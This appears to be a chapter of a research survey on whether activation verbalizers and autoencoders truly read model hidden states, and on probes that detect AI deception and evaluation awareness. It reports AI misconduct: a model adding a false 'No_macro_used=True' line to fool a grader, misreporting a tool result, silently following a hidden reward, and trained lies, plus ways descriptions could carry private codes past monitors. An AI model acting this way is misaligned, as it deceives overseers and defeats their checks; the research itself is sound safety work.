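A verbalizer that has read only the gist of a medical record can still write "40 mg", because it knows from its own training which doses are common. If the record does mention 40 mg, the description is correct, but the verbalizer may have guessed. Suppose it reads the detail from the hidden state in a share r of cases, and otherwise guesses with a probability g of being right. The share of its correct details that it actually read is then

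r / (r + (1 − r)g).

If r is 10% and g is 15%, which is plausible for a common dose, the share is 43%. For an unusual surname with g at 0.1%, it is 99%. A correct rare name is therefore much better evidence of reading than a correct common dose. But this reasoning requires knowing the right answer, and nobody knows it when the description is about what the model is thinking. Researchers have developed several indirect tests for such cases.

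### Comparing with a model that sees only text

One test is whether a verbalizer does better than a model that is given the text but not the hidden states. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* defines privileged information as what someone can learn from a model's internal states but not by prompting it. The researchers tested LatentQA and Patchscopes on six kinds of factual question from earlier work, such as which currency a country uses. For Llama 3.1 8B, LatentQA averaged 64% and Patchscopes 38%. Llama also averaged 64% when given only the input text and the question. For Ministral 8B, this text-only baseline did best, averaging 68%, compared with 61% for LatentQA and 27% for Patchscopes.

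The researchers then trained an inverter to reconstruct the input from the hidden states of all positions at one layer, and had an ordinary copy of Llama answer from the reconstruction. The copy again averaged 64%. A verbalizer could therefore succeed on this benchmark by recovering the text and answering from its own knowledge. The benchmark can't rule out that LatentQA works this way, though this result doesn't prove that it does.

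A better test gives the model knowledge that the verbalizer lacks. The researchers trained models on biographies of invented people, each with a home country, a favourite food and four other attributes. When the attributes fitted the stereotypes suggested by the people's names, LatentQA identified the country 72% of the time. When the researchers shuffled the attributes among the people, this fell to 3%. The verbalizers' answers then matched the original attributes better than those the models had learned, so the verbalizers were probably inferring the answers from the names.

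With made-up people and made-up attributes, both verbalizers scored zero on everything. That result is harder to interpret, because the correct answers were words they had never seen. The facts may also have been hard to find in the hidden states, since a linear probe was right only 18–38% of the time in a later version with at most ten possible answers per attribute.

In the reverse experiment, the verbalizer had learned about the invented people and the model had not. LatentQA still scored 12–45%, although the model's hidden states contained nothing about these people's attributes. Guessing among ten or fewer answers would explain some of these scores.

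Activation oracles can also supply reasoning the model did not do. In an experiment posted on a forum in 2026, Qwen3-8B had to answer competition mathematics problems without written reasoning. An oracle that received Qwen's hidden states over the problem text often wrote a convincing solution with the right answer. It did so about as often when Qwen's answer was badly wrong, so the oracle had apparently recovered the problem from those states and solved it itself.

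As a text-only baseline for natural language autoencoders, the same experiment had Claude Sonnet 4.6 write imitation descriptions from the problem statements alone. A single imitation usually reconstructed the hidden state less well than the real description, but the best of ten did equally well. The autoencoders also seemed too imprecise to capture small numerical details. When versions of a problem differed only in the price of a can of soup, the average hidden state was closer to each version's hidden state than the autoencoders' reconstructions were.

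Beating a text-only baseline isn't conclusive either, because the baseline model may be too weak, as Qwen3-8B was in some of Bazzani and Mossing's tests.

### Changing one claim

Autoencoders have a built-in measure of quality. Anthropic considers a description good if it leads to an accurate reconstruction of the hidden state. To find out how much this score depends on individual claims, Dingeto used a released autoencoder for Qwen-2.5-7B and changed one claim at a time to a false alternative. If r(z) is the reconstruction score for a description z, the effect of claim c is

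Δ(c) = r(z) − r(z with c changed).

The score is the cosine similarity between the real and reconstructed hidden states, rescaled so that 0 is the level for mismatched pairs and 1 is a perfect match. Dingeto calls a claim grounded if changing it lowers the score by more than a chosen threshold.

The descriptions averaged 0.84, but only 2.1% of 1,517 specific claims were grounded at a threshold of 0.05. The share was 4.2% at 0.02 and 1.6% at 0.10. These results depend on careful editing. The first model Dingeto used to write the edits made valid ones only 68% of the time. Its invalid edits usually changed surrounding text as well, and they inflated the grounded share about sevenfold. The replacement model made valid edits 99.3% of the time.

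Dingeto treats the 2.1% as a lower bound because the reconstruction score is not very sensitive. In a control, a related test detected a topic known to be in the hidden state only 28% of the time. If the test that changes a claim also detects only 28% of grounded claims, the true share of grounded claims would be 2.1% / 0.28 = 7.5%, still a small minority.

The 2% grounded share also understates how many claims are true. In another test of the same autoencoder, about a quarter of claims were true. A verbalizer may read "Redmond" correctly from the hidden state, but if the reconstructor doesn't use the word, changing it won't affect the reconstruction score. The grounding test therefore shows which claims the score supports, but it can't show that the rest are invented.

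### False words that help reconstruction

A claim can also be grounded but false. Dingeto found many examples in the artificial stories, where the truth is known. In one, Mia is in a forest with a compass, but the verbalizer described her at a market with a mirror. The description scored 0.94, and changing "mirror" to another object lowered the score by 0.11. The reconstructor had learned to associate this verbalizer's use of "mirror" with certain hidden states, whether or not the story contained a mirror. Dingeto calls such wording a private code and found it in all five standard training runs.

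To check that the codes were private, Dingeto trained another reconstructor without the verbalizer's descriptions. For the details where codes had appeared, the grounded share fell from 53–89% to 8–23%, while true claims stayed grounded. An independent reconstructor can therefore expose a private code, but it cannot identify true claims that neither reconstructor uses.

Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, proves that no reconstruction score can rule out such codes. Let V be the verbalizer, R the reconstructor and σ any reversible rewording, such as swapping "gave" and "did not give" wherever they occur. If the verbalizer applies σ to everything it writes and the reconstructor undoes it before reading, then

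R(σ⁻¹(σ(V(h)))) = R(V(h)).

Every reconstruction is the same as before, but a person reading about the nurse now gets the opposite claim. The proof shows only that such a pair could exist. Training is unlikely to produce a complete swap, because it starts from ordinary English summaries and penalises large departures from them.

Those starting summaries greatly affect how plausible the autoencoder's claims are. In another forum experiment from 2026, which Denamganaï cites, researchers told Claude to write false summaries and then trained an autoencoder for Qwen2.5-7B as usual. It explained 68% of the variance, compared with 70% for one trained on ordinary summaries, but only 0.7% of its claims were plausible given the text, compared with 7.6% for the ordinary one.

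A few true words about the end of the text may account for most of the score, so the false claims need not have contained a code. Claude's false summaries usually still quoted the end of the text correctly. An autoencoder that started from only the last paragraph of each ordinary summary, which describes the final token, explained 67% of the variance. The 7.6% is also low compared with the results for Anthropic's autoencoder for Claude Opus 4.6, whose claims were plausible 64% of the time for themes, 28% for entities and 24% for details.

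Denamganaï also tested directly whether descriptions help a reader choose between similar claims. Each test had one true account of a conversation and eight altered versions, each with one or two claims changed. The score was the share of altered versions that the reader ranked below the true account, adjusted so that 0% is the score with evidence from unrelated conversations. A language model reading the autoencoder's descriptions scored 12% for Qwen2.5-7B and about 25% for Gemma 3 12B. When it read the conversations themselves, it scored 92–100%.

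Readers could usually tell which conversation a description came from, but not which of several similar accounts of that conversation was true. When the alternatives were accounts of other conversations, they scored 58–74% for Qwen. An activation oracle's answers raised the score on similar accounts to only 19%, so the problem is not specific to autoencoders.

Private codes do not seem to be the main cause. For Qwen, a reconstructor from the other model family separated the accounts no worse than the original, even though it had never trained with this verbalizer. For Gemma, the original reconstructor had some advantage, which suggests a private code, but it also did poorly on similar accounts.

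### Changing every name

A forum post from July 2026 seems to contradict Dingeto's finding that the score hardly depends on specifics. Its author trained an autoencoder for Qwen 3.6-27B and edited 400 descriptions in two ways. Replacing all the names, numbers and quotations with others of the same kind lowered the explained fraction of variance by an average of 0.219. Rewriting the themes and style while keeping the specifics lowered it by 0.072. The difference was larger for Anthropic's released autoencoders (0.394 against 0.103). Yet about 90% of the specifics in the author's own descriptions had no support in the text.

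The number of edits may explain much of the conflict. If a description contains twelve specifics and their effects add up, a total drop of 0.219 is about 0.018 for each, below Dingeto's lowest threshold. The two scores are on different scales and the effects may not add up, but both results could be true of the same autoencoder. Specifics can also be redundant. If a description mentions Microsoft, Bing Maps and Redmond, changing one still leaves two references to the same company.

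The edits also didn't separate specifics from themes cleanly. In one example, "Bing Maps" became "Stripe Payment" and "Redmond" became "Austin", and the score fell by 0.89. But Stripe processes payments, so this changed the theme as well as the name. Replacing Bing Maps with Google Maps would have been a fairer test. And a description relabelled as financial accounting still suggests mapping software if it mentions Bing Maps. The experiment therefore probably overstates how much names matter and understates how much themes do.

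Dingeto's evidence that the score depends on gist has a similar weakness. Paraphrasing the descriptions lowered the score only from 0.84 to 0.75, while masking the content words lowered it to 0.04. This shows that meaning matters more than exact wording. However, content words include both names and theme words, so masking them all cannot show which kind matters more. A better experiment would replace the names in the same descriptions, one at a time and then together, with other names from the same field.

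A false name can help reconstruction without being a private code. If the text contains the name "Mike" and the description has "James" instead, the reconstructor may use "James" only as a sign that the text contains an English man's first name, which is true. An independent reconstructor would probably use "James" the same way, but it could make little use of a code like "mirror".

### Repetition, deletion and agreement

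Someone reading a single description can more simply check whether its claims recur over several tokens. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues give more weight to claims that do, which should filter out random errors. If a verbalizer invented the same false dose at 20% of positions, independently each time, it would do so at three given positions only 0.8% of the time. But neighbouring hidden states share a gist, and a verbalizer that guesses from it may make the same guess at each one, so repetition is weaker evidence against systematic guesses than against random errors.

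Another test is to delete a claim and measure how much worse the reconstruction gets. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026), a philosophical critique, discusses Anthropic's results from this test. On average, deleting true claims about the text worsened the reconstruction more than deleting false ones, and deleting related false claims worsened it more than deleting unrelated ones. Both trends were noisy, so the effect of a deletion is only weak evidence about any particular claim.

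One can ask an activation oracle the same question repeatedly and count how often its answers agree. Torrielli, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech tested this on the secret-word task with four oracles and 6,000 samples for each. They took the most common of twenty answers and used the fraction of the twenty that matched it as the confidence score. A confidence score is calibrated if, for example, answers with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time. The table compares agreement at the default sampling temperature with two other methods.

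| Source of the confidence | Accuracy | Separation of right from wrong (AUC) |
|---|---|---|
| A number the oracle writes | 22–43% | 0.40–0.53 |
| Agreement among twenty answers | 22–43% | 0.72–0.89 |
| Relative probabilities of twenty listed words | 53–65% | 0.92–0.96 |

The written number was useless; one oracle wrote "100" almost every time. Agreement was much better, though the confidence still differed from actual accuracy by 6 to 18 percentage points on average, depending on the oracle. Scoring a list of candidates worked best, but an investigator looking for an unknown secret has no such list. The method also always chooses a listed word, even if none is right.

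Agreement measures how consistent an oracle is, and an oracle can be consistent without having read the hidden state. An oracle that answered "Ms Smith" about every patient would agree with itself perfectly. The secret-word test limits this problem because each of the model's twenty versions has a different secret, so a constant answer would be right only 5% of the time. The test's results may not carry over to longer claims, where an oracle could be consistent about the theme but wrong about who did what.

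Choosing the most truthful of several descriptions helps only a little. When Dingeto had a judge do this with five autoencoder descriptions, the share of false claims fell from 75% to 69%.

### Rewarding accurate details

The researcher who ran the entity-swap experiment also tried to reduce invention during training, by adding a reward for the share of names and numbers in a description that appeared in the source text. Over 800 training steps, this share rose from 0.124 to 0.417, and reconstruction improved slightly, from 0.413 to 0.419. Language-model judges preferred the new descriptions 84% of the time. Accuracy and reconstruction can improve together, at least for this model.

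However, more than half of the names and numbers still did not appear in the text. The check looked only for exact matches, so it would give full marks to "Mr Alvarez did not give the nurse 40 mg on Tuesday" if those details appeared in the text, even if the statement was false. It also favours copying from the source, which an overseer can usually read anyway. It cannot check a claim about the model's own reasoning.

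Dingeto tried rewarding the verbalizer for grounded claims instead. The reward increased, but a separate audit found no increase in the share of grounded claims. The verbalizer had mostly learned to combine and rearrange its sentences in ways that scored better.

Dingeto's alternative, called RECAP, changes the model under study. During training, small linear predictors try to read chosen content from a hidden state, and the model learns to make this easier while still predicting text. The total loss is

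L = L(next token) + w × L(predictors),

where w sets the weight of the second goal. After this training, the verbalizers for the artificial stories stated the chosen details correctly almost every time, and no private codes appeared.

Dingeto also tested RECAP on Pythia-160M, a small model trained on ordinary text. The chosen content was whether each of 64 words had appeared recently, and which of them, if any, stood eight tokens back. Newly trained probes could then detect these words with an AUC of 0.97–0.99, compared with 0.77–0.80 for a control model. Prediction loss rose by an average of 0.010 nats, which is not clearly different from zero. This corresponds to an increase of about 1% in perplexity, the effective number of options for the next token. With 512 words, loss rose by 0.14–0.20 nats and perplexity by 15–22%.

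The benefit for verbalizers was smaller. On the RECAP model, 44% of the words the verbalizer named had really appeared, compared with 6% on the control. The remaining shortfall came from the readout, because a probe on the same hidden states did much better. Dingeto therefore recommends checking the verbalizer with the probe, which ranked true claims above false ones with an AUC of 0.965 on the RECAP model and 0.823 on the control.

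RECAP cannot help with a model that someone else already trained and froze, or with content that nobody chose in advance. On words outside the chosen list, the probe did no better on the RECAP-trained model than on the control model. Most of the benefit disappeared within 250 steps of further training without the predictors, although applying them every tenth step preserved much of it. The Pythia tests covered only the presence of individual words and the identity of the word at one position, so it is unknown whether RECAP would be a practical way to keep a whole proposition readable.

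### Identifying a state and explaining it

Šekrst and Geld argue that even an accurate reconstruction leaves the most important part of a description untested. Suppose a description lists words that a state responds to, such as "sorry" and "unfortunately", and adds that the model is deciding to soften bad news. The reconstructor may be able to find the right vector from the words alone. If so, deleting the explanation of what the state does, or replacing it with a claim that the model is estimating the reader's social class, would hardly change the score.

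They contrast this with an experiment in which Claude 3.5 Haiku had to name the capital of the state containing Dallas. The researchers proposed that the model first identified Texas and then its capital, Austin. When they replaced the internal feature for Texas with one for California, the model answered "Sacramento". Their explanation predicted this specific change in behaviour, so the experiment could have shown it to be wrong.

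A good reply to this argument is that researchers can test an autoencoder's descriptions in the same way. In the steering experiment, for example, changing "rabbit" to "mouse" in the description often changed Claude's rhyme. In another test, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed a description from even numbers being rewarded to even numbers being penalised, and the model's choices changed too. The words in these descriptions clearly correspond to something that can affect behaviour.

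Šekrst and Geld respond that this evidence came from the steering, not from the reconstruction score. They add that the vector for "penalised" may act much like a new instruction in the prompt, so the result doesn't establish what the original state was. Both points seem right and limit what we can conclude from steering, but it is still useful. The rabbit experiment supports the claim about the planned rhyme, though not the false quotations in the same description.

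They propose editing a claim and checking whether the reconstruction changes. If it doesn't, the score gives the claim no support. If it does, researchers can steer the model with the difference between the two reconstructions and check whether its behaviour changes as the claim predicts. Most specific claims would fail the first step, going by Dingeto's figures for Qwen-2.5-7B.

Claims that pass still need a control, as the mathematics experiment shows. Asked for the smallest n for which 2ⁿ + 1 and 2ⁿ − 1 are both composite, Gemma answered 561 instead of 6. The autoencoder's description mentioned Carmichael numbers, composite numbers that pass a common test for primes, and 561 is the smallest of them. When the researchers edited the description to refer to powers of two and steered Gemma with the difference, it answered 6. This correction is weak evidence that the description had identified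 the mistake, because unrelated edits worked almost as often. Across 65 problems, steering with an edit to the problem's own description corrected 11 answers, and steering with an edit from a random other problem corrected 10.

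## Reading belief, intention and deception

Reading a model's beliefs or intentions from its hidden states requires identifying the model's attitude to a claim as well as the claim itself. If a verbalizer correctly reports that a hidden state contains the claim "Mr Alvarez got his 40 mg on Tuesday", an overseer still doesn't know whether the model believes the claim, is supposing it for the sake of argument, or is about to write it in a record while treating it as false. Philosophers call such stances propositional attitudes.

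### From a proposition to an attitude

Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, argues that we need to know both the proposition a system represents and its attitude toward that proposition. A list of active concepts is not enough, because a system in which "kill" and "humans" are active could be representing "Kill humans" or "Don't kill humans". Knowing the proposition is not enough either, because a system that represents a war may believe one has broken out or have it as a goal.

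Chalmers proposes the long-term aim of thought logging, in which one system records the most important attitudes of a second system while the second one runs. For a chess program, the log might contain the goal of winning, a judgement that moving the queen to f8 will win (with a probability of 0.8), the goal of making that move, and the move itself. He distinguishes currently active attitudes, which a neural network would encode in its activations, from inactive ones, which it would encode in its weights. Hidden states could therefore reveal a goal the model is acting on, but perhaps not one that only a different prompt would activate.

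One of Chalmers's examples is a thermostat, which can represent that the room is at 60 degrees while aiming for 70. Both states concern the room's temperature, but the second is a goal because the thermostat acts to bring it about. Chalmers uses "belief" and "goal" in this thin sense where necessary, so his programme does not depend on whether AI systems have minds. But it requires knowing how a system uses its states, which a probe trained on correlations does not measure.

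Chalmers finds that each existing method falls short of a thought log:

- Causal tracing, which uses activation patching to find where a model stores a fact, handles one fact at a time, and the edits based on it are fragile. After researchers edit a model to place the Eiffel Tower in Rome, it still does not complete "Rome has a tower called" with "the Eiffel Tower".
- Probes can read some propositions, such as which piece is on a given square in the board game Othello. They need labelled examples, though, and it is unclear how to get labels for goals. Propositional probes assemble claims from parts but have a fixed list of relations.
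- Sparse autoencoders can find concepts that nobody chose in advance, but they mostly do not combine them into propositions.
- A written chain of thought already consists of propositions and can state goals, but it may be incomplete or misrepresent the model's actual reasoning.

He wrote this before activation oracles and natural language autoencoders existed. Their outputs are closer to the format of a thought log, because a sentence can express an attitude as well as a proposition, but the sentence may be wrong.

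A probe can detect a concept in a model's hidden states even when the model has been told to avoid it. In *The Attentional White Bear Effect in Transformer Language Models*, Ramnauth and Scassellati (2026) told models not to mention certain concepts and kept only the cases where the models obeyed. With Llama 3.1 8B's hidden states averaged over tokens, probe scores for the forbidden concept were up to 0.63 higher, on a scale from 0 to 1, than for prompts that left the concept out. They were close to the scores for prompts that asked for it. Some of this increase occurs because the instruction contains the word, but scores also rose when the instruction described the concept without naming it. A probe that detects "knife" therefore cannot show whether a model intends to write about knives or to avoid them.

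### What counts as deception

On a simple definition, a speaker deceives a hearer by asserting a claim p while believing that p is false and intending the hearer to believe it. In the table, p is "Mr Alvarez got his 40 mg on Tuesday", which is false.

| Situation | Asserts p | Believes p is false | Aims for the hearer to believe p | Text is about deception |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A nurse tells a doctor p to hide the missed dose | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
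| A novelist has a dishonest nurse say p | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| A fraud-prevention lesson shows p as a forged entry | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| A nurse misreads the chart and reports p | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| A model plays a dishonest nurse at a user's request | Only in character | Probably | Not if the user knows it is a game | Yes |

Only the first nurse clearly deceives anyone, and her statement is about medication. A detector that responds to deception as a topic would flag the novel and the lesson but miss her. The nurse who made an honest mistake says the same words, so only their beliefs and aims distinguish them. The role-play is harder to classify because the model's answer could mislead a doctor who received it without knowing about the game, whether or not the model intended this.

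Several of the benchmarks require only the first two conditions for lying. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, focus on strategic deception, meaning systematic attempts to cause a false belief in order to achieve something. Their definition includes true but misleading statements, such as "I gave him his medication" said by a nurse who means Monday's dose.

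The aim is the hardest condition to establish. Smith and colleagues at Google DeepMind compare a stick insect, whose body misleads predators without any intention, with a poker player who bluffs because of what an opponent will conclude. Some animals fall in between. A dog may learn to whine at the door to get into the garden without realising that its owner thinks it needs the toilet. A model that has learned to give wrong answers whenever the user is called Alice may be more like the dog than the poker player. One way to test this is to change what the hearer believes and see whether the behaviour changes accordingly.

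### From truth probes to deception probes

In 2023, Azaria and Mitchell trained classifiers to distinguish true statements from false ones using a model's hidden states. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) reports that Levinstein and Herrmann then found that these classifiers misjudged negated versions of statements from the training data. A classifier that detected truth would reverse its answer when a statement is negated, so these classifiers must have relied partly on something else that correlated with truth in the training data.

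*How to Catch an AI Liar* (2023) describes another early approach, which does not need hidden states. After a suspected lie, the method asks the model a fixed set of unrelated yes-or-no questions and gives the answers to a simple classifier. Although trained on cases where GPT-3.5 was instructed to lie about facts, the classifier also worked on other models and other kinds of lie.

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues studied strategic deception in 2025. As Natarajan and colleagues describe the method, the researchers put the same factual statement after each of two instructions, one telling the model to pretend to be an honest person making statements about the world and the other a deceptive person. They cut off the statement's last five tokens, leaving, for example, "The blue whale is the". They then trained a linear probe to predict from the remaining tokens which instruction preceded the statement.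 The probe achieved AUCs above 0.96 in more elaborate scenarios, including one where a model playing a stock trader concealed insider trading.

In the headline result, the probe caught at least 96% of deceptive responses while flagging 1% of ordinary ones. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) could reproduce this only by copying an apparent error in the released code, which set the threshold using individual tokens instead of whole responses. When they corrected the threshold, the detection rate fell to 73.2%.

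The training data for this probe contains no actual deception, because the researchers supplied the words and the model did not choose to say anything false. The words are the same in both conditions, so the probe learned the effect of an instruction to be deceptive. That instruction might give the model an intention to deceive, but it might also bring up the topic of deception or lead the model to adopt a character. In later tests, the probe often flagged fiction and role-play.

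Natarajan and colleagues nevertheless conclude that such probes detect deceptive intent and not particular content. They trained 2,000 probes on Gemma 2 9B and found that the choice of instructions explained 70.6% of the variation in performance, compared with 2.5% for the choice of facts. The facts therefore hardly matter, but the large effect of the instructions does not show that the probes detect intent, because different instructions also suggest different subjects, tones and characters.

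They also found that no single pair of instructions worked well on every dataset. The original pair averaged an AUC of 0.689 across ten datasets, while the best pair for each dataset, chosen with hindsight, averaged 0.797. On questions where a model knows a fact but is under pressure to deny it, the probe using the original pair scored 0.374, which is below chance. A probe whose instructions described dishonesty under pressure scored 0.697.

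Success on new facts can also mislead. In *Rift* (2026), a probe trained on a small model's lies about geography perfectly identified its lies about science and history. But the lies shared a template, and the paper acknowledges that the probe may have learned the template rather than the deception. *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (2026) found that being able to detect deception does not guarantee being able to control it.

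### The same denial, true and false

Liars' Bench, a 2025 benchmark by Kretschmar and colleagues, tests detectors on a wider range of lies. Its seven datasets contain 72,863 honest and dishonest responses from four open models. *The Geometry of Lies* (Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues, 2026) reports that probes trained on pairs of instructions perform close to chance on most of these datasets, at a threshold that flags 1% of ordinary answers.

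The hardest dataset asks models whether they know the answer to a hazardous question. When a model lies here, it nearly always denies knowing an answer it has given elsewhere. On Llama 3.3 70B, the benchmark's probe had an AUC of 0.12, so it usually scored honest answers as more deceptive than lies. A similar probe at the middle layer ranked the responses well but flagged no lies at the benchmark's threshold.

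High scores on this dataset can be just as misleading. Of Llama's 139 lies, 125 are denials of knowledge, so checking whether a response denies knowledge detects lies with an AUC of 0.916, without using hidden states. Al Zami and colleagues therefore compared 78 lies and 112 honest responses that all read "I do not know the answer." Projecting Llama's hidden states onto directions derived from deceptive and honest role-play separated the two groups no better than projecting them onto random directions.

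They then built a direction from knowledge itself. They had Claude Opus write 60 questions that the model could answer and 60 that nobody could, such as questions about unrecorded details of real places, and followed each with the same denials. The direction is

average hidden state (answerable) − average hidden state (unanswerable).

It separated lies from identically worded honest denials on two of the four models and narrowly on a third. This is a good test design because the wording of the reply can't explain the result. But the questions differed, and a classifier given only their text could tell the two sets apart 95% of the time, or 86% for a later, more closely matched set.

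At best, this direction reads whether the model knows its denial is false, which is one of the three conditions for deception. It was also too inaccurate to use alone. At a threshold that flagged 1% of each dataset's honest answers, none of six detectors caught more than 47% of the lies on any model.

### Beliefs in character

Smith and colleagues show that it can be hard to say what a model believes when its prompt describes a situation. In one honesty test, Gemini 2.5 Pro plays an agent who has to tell the president whether a secure facility has had a breach. Gemini gave a false assurance, which the test counts as dishonest, but its reply included stage directions about its posture and voice, as if it were writing fiction. After such prompts, Gemini nearly always identified itself as Gemini again when told it could stop role-playing.

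A different prompt told Gemini that it was Qwen, another company's model, and Gemini kept claiming to be Qwen under ordinary questioning. Smith and colleagues think this prompt changed Gemini's belief about its identity. If so, the claim was an honest mistake, and a correct deception detector should not flag it. An outsider can't easily tell which prompts change a model's beliefs and which only make it play a role.

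von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, avoid this difficulty by judging every answer against what the model consistently says as an ordinary assistant. They had three models adopt 15 characters with false beliefs, such as a flat-earther and an astronomer who thinks the Sun goes around the Earth. Anything that contradicts the assistant's usual view counts as a lie, because users see the same false content whatever the reason for it.

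Most existing probes seemed to work at first, when each false answer followed a character's prompt and each true answer followed the ordinary assistant's prompt. A probe could succeed in this setup by recognising the prompt, so the researchers then put both answers after the character's prompt. They also devised a test of obedience, in which the model had to answer a question such as "What is 7 + 6?" in square brackets. The two answers were "(13)", which is true but disobeys the instruction, and "[11]", which is false but obeys it. The table gives AUCs for Llama 3.3 70B, where 1 means the probe always ranked true answers as more truthful than false ones.

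| What the probe was trained on | Different prompts | Same character prompt | Obedience test |
|---|---|---|---|
| True and false statements | 0.628 | 0.607 | 0.070 |
| Honest and deceptive instructions | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.170 |
| Characters with a motive to be honest or to deceive | 0.941 | 0.819 | 0.393 |
| The model's answer to "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 0.141 |
| Honest and dishonest replies to the same prompt | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.032 |
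| von Klinski and colleagues' own data | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 |

Nearly all the earlier probes in the table ranked "[11]" above "(13)", so they had largely learned to detect obedience. This makes sense, since models usually learn honesty and instruction-following together.

To separate truth from obedience, von Klinski and colleagues added training examples in which the system prompt tells the model to answer incorrectly, so the true answer is the disobedient one. Their probe's perfect score on the obedience test is unsurprising because they trained it for this purpose. Its score of 0.976 on the characters is better evidence because it never trained on them. Other confounding factors probably remain. On Gemma 4, the "Did you lie?" probe scored almost perfectly on the obedience test and two similar tests, but only 0.171 when both answers followed the character's prompt.

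The new probe seems to detect whether a statement agrees with what the assistant would normally say. That would be useful for catching falsehoods, but it would not reveal the speaker's aim. The probe would respond the same way to a deceptive model as to one openly playing a flat-earther at a user's request.

### Lies learned in training

Prompted lies may not resemble the lies of a model that acquired a hidden goal in training. Researchers can train models to say false things, but the models may come to believe them or say them by reflex. Cooney and colleagues, from the UK's AI Security Institute, surveyed seven families of models that other researchers had trained to hide something and found limited evidence that most held the beliefs they were supposed to be hiding.

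Researchers trained 13 new versions of two Qwen models that reason in writing before they answer. One learned that its user is a woman and that it must deny knowing this. When asked to translate "Yesterday I went to the bakery" into French, it used the feminine form "allée". When asked directly about the user's gender, it said it had no information, although it had written in its reasoning that it knew. Using a belief in an unrelated task is better evidence that a model holds it than stating it, because it shows the belief affecting what the model does.

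The table shows the median balanced accuracy, which is the average of the accuracy on lies and on honest answers. Chance is 0.5.

| Detector | Prompted lies | Trained lies |
|---|---|---|
| Probe trained on honest and deceptive instructions | 0.85 | 0.52 |
| Probe on the answer to "Did you lie?" | 0.81 | 0.65 |
| Unrelated follow-up questions | 0.85 | 0.50 |

Part of this drop comes from the thresholds. The instruction-trained probe still had an AUC of 0.75 on trained lies, so it often ranked lies above honest answers even though it classified them at close to chance. It also performed poorly when a prompt rather than training made the model hide the user's gender, so training is not the only cause of its failure. The "Did you lie?" probe did well on the prompted version, which suggests that training made those lies harder for that probe to detect.

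A language model that read the written reasoning scored 0.82 on the trained lies. But Cooney and colleagues kept only the cases where the reasoning revealed the belief, which gave this method an advantage. To test a lie detector, researchers must already know what the model believes, so they tend to select lies that some method can already detect, as happened here. Smith and colleagues also discuss this circularity.

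### Does Claude know it is being tested?

Evaluation awareness is simpler than deception because it consists of believing one proposition, "this is an evaluation". Developers want to know about it because a model that believes it is being evaluated may behave better than usual. In one of Anthropic's tests, Claude Opus 4.6 has the chance to blackmail an engineer who plans to shut it down. In one transcript, the model declined and expressed no suspicion in its written reasoning, but the autoencoder's descriptions included "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

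To measure this across many transcripts, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues took 50 random tokens from the model's responses in each transcript and had a grader check the descriptions for references to a test or benchmark. They counted a transcript as showing awareness if at least one description contained such a reference. The share of these transcripts was above 5% on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on 7 of those 10 the model never mentioned being tested. Among 50 ordinary coding conversations from inside Anthropic, the share was 4%.

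That 4% comes from only two transcripts, so the 95% confidence interval for the true rate is about 0.5% to 14%. An evaluation with a rate of 6% would not clearly differ from these controls. Both flagged conversations were about designing evaluations, so in these cases the measure apparently responded to evaluation as a topic, not to a belief about the model's own situation.

The measure can also miss awareness of being tested. In the blackmail test, it detected awareness less often than Opus 4.6 expressed it in writing. If a relevant passage makes up 1% of a response, a random sample of 50 tokens will miss it about 60% of the time. Sampling does not explain every miss, because even the descriptions of tokens next to the written remarks showed no awareness. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore treat the rates as relative. A rate of 20% does not mean that the model assigns a 20% probability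 to being in a test, or that it believes this 20% of the time.

They tried two ways of changing the model's belief. In the first, they added or subtracted a direction computed from the difference between a prompt stating that the model is being tested and a matched control prompt. On all six evaluations they sampled, measured awareness rose when they added the direction and fell when they subtracted it. In the second, they had Claude rewrite prompts from eleven evaluations to look more realistic. A formal chemistry question, for instance, became a casual request from someone who had just made the compound in a lab. Awareness fell or stayed the same on every evaluation, though several differences were within the noise.

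Šekrst and Geld reply that these experiments do not show a belief. A hidden state that encodes how artificial a prompt looks, or whether it has the format of a benchmark, would change in the same direction under the same treatments. Some of the positive descriptions support this weaker reading. One reads only "Consistent with swebench task format", which refers to a coding benchmark, and a model could recognise that format without believing that it is being tested.

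The steering experiment counts somewhat against artificiality as the whole explanation, because the steering direction came from a statement about testing. But that statement also brings up the subject of testing, which may be all that the autoencoder detected. A better experiment would separate whether a prompt looks artificial from whether it is a test, using real requests that look like benchmark questions and tests that look like real requests. If the model was treating the situation as a test, its behaviour should also change in ways that artificial wording alone would not explain.

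### The wrong tool result, the macro and the reward

When the rigged code tool returned 492, Opus 4.6 reported 491. By the simple definition, the statement "the answer is 491" was not deceptive, since it was true and the model had worked it out itself. But the report may have been deceptive in implying that the tool had returned 491. According to the system prompt, users could not see the tool's output and the model was to report results accurately, so the user had no way to notice the difference. The autoencoder's references to deception and incorrectness at the answer token could mean that the model knew its report was misleading, or that it had recognised the tool's output as wrong. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues conclude that the model had not planned to deceive, which seems more plausible, but the word "deception" in a description does not show which claim it concerns.

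The macro case looks more like deception. Claude Mythos Preview was told to complete a task without macros, which are shortcuts that stand for longer pieces of code. It used one anyway and added the line "No_macro_used=True" to its script. The line is false, and the macro in the same script is good evidence that the model knew this. The transcript doesn't show the model's aim in adding the line. The autoencoder's descriptions referred to a grader and described the line as a trick to mislead it, although the model's written output mentioned none of this.

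This makes the description valuable but hard to check. A verbalizer is a full language model, so if it detected a macro and a false denial, it could infer on its own that the denial was a trick. A person reading the script could easily guess the same words.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues studied a simpler case of this kind with Opus 4.6. The user asked for an odd number, but the system prompt contained a formula that rewarded even ones. The model always gave an odd number when the formula was absent, but almost always gave an even one when it was present, and never mentioned the reward. The reward for even numbers did appear in the descriptions.

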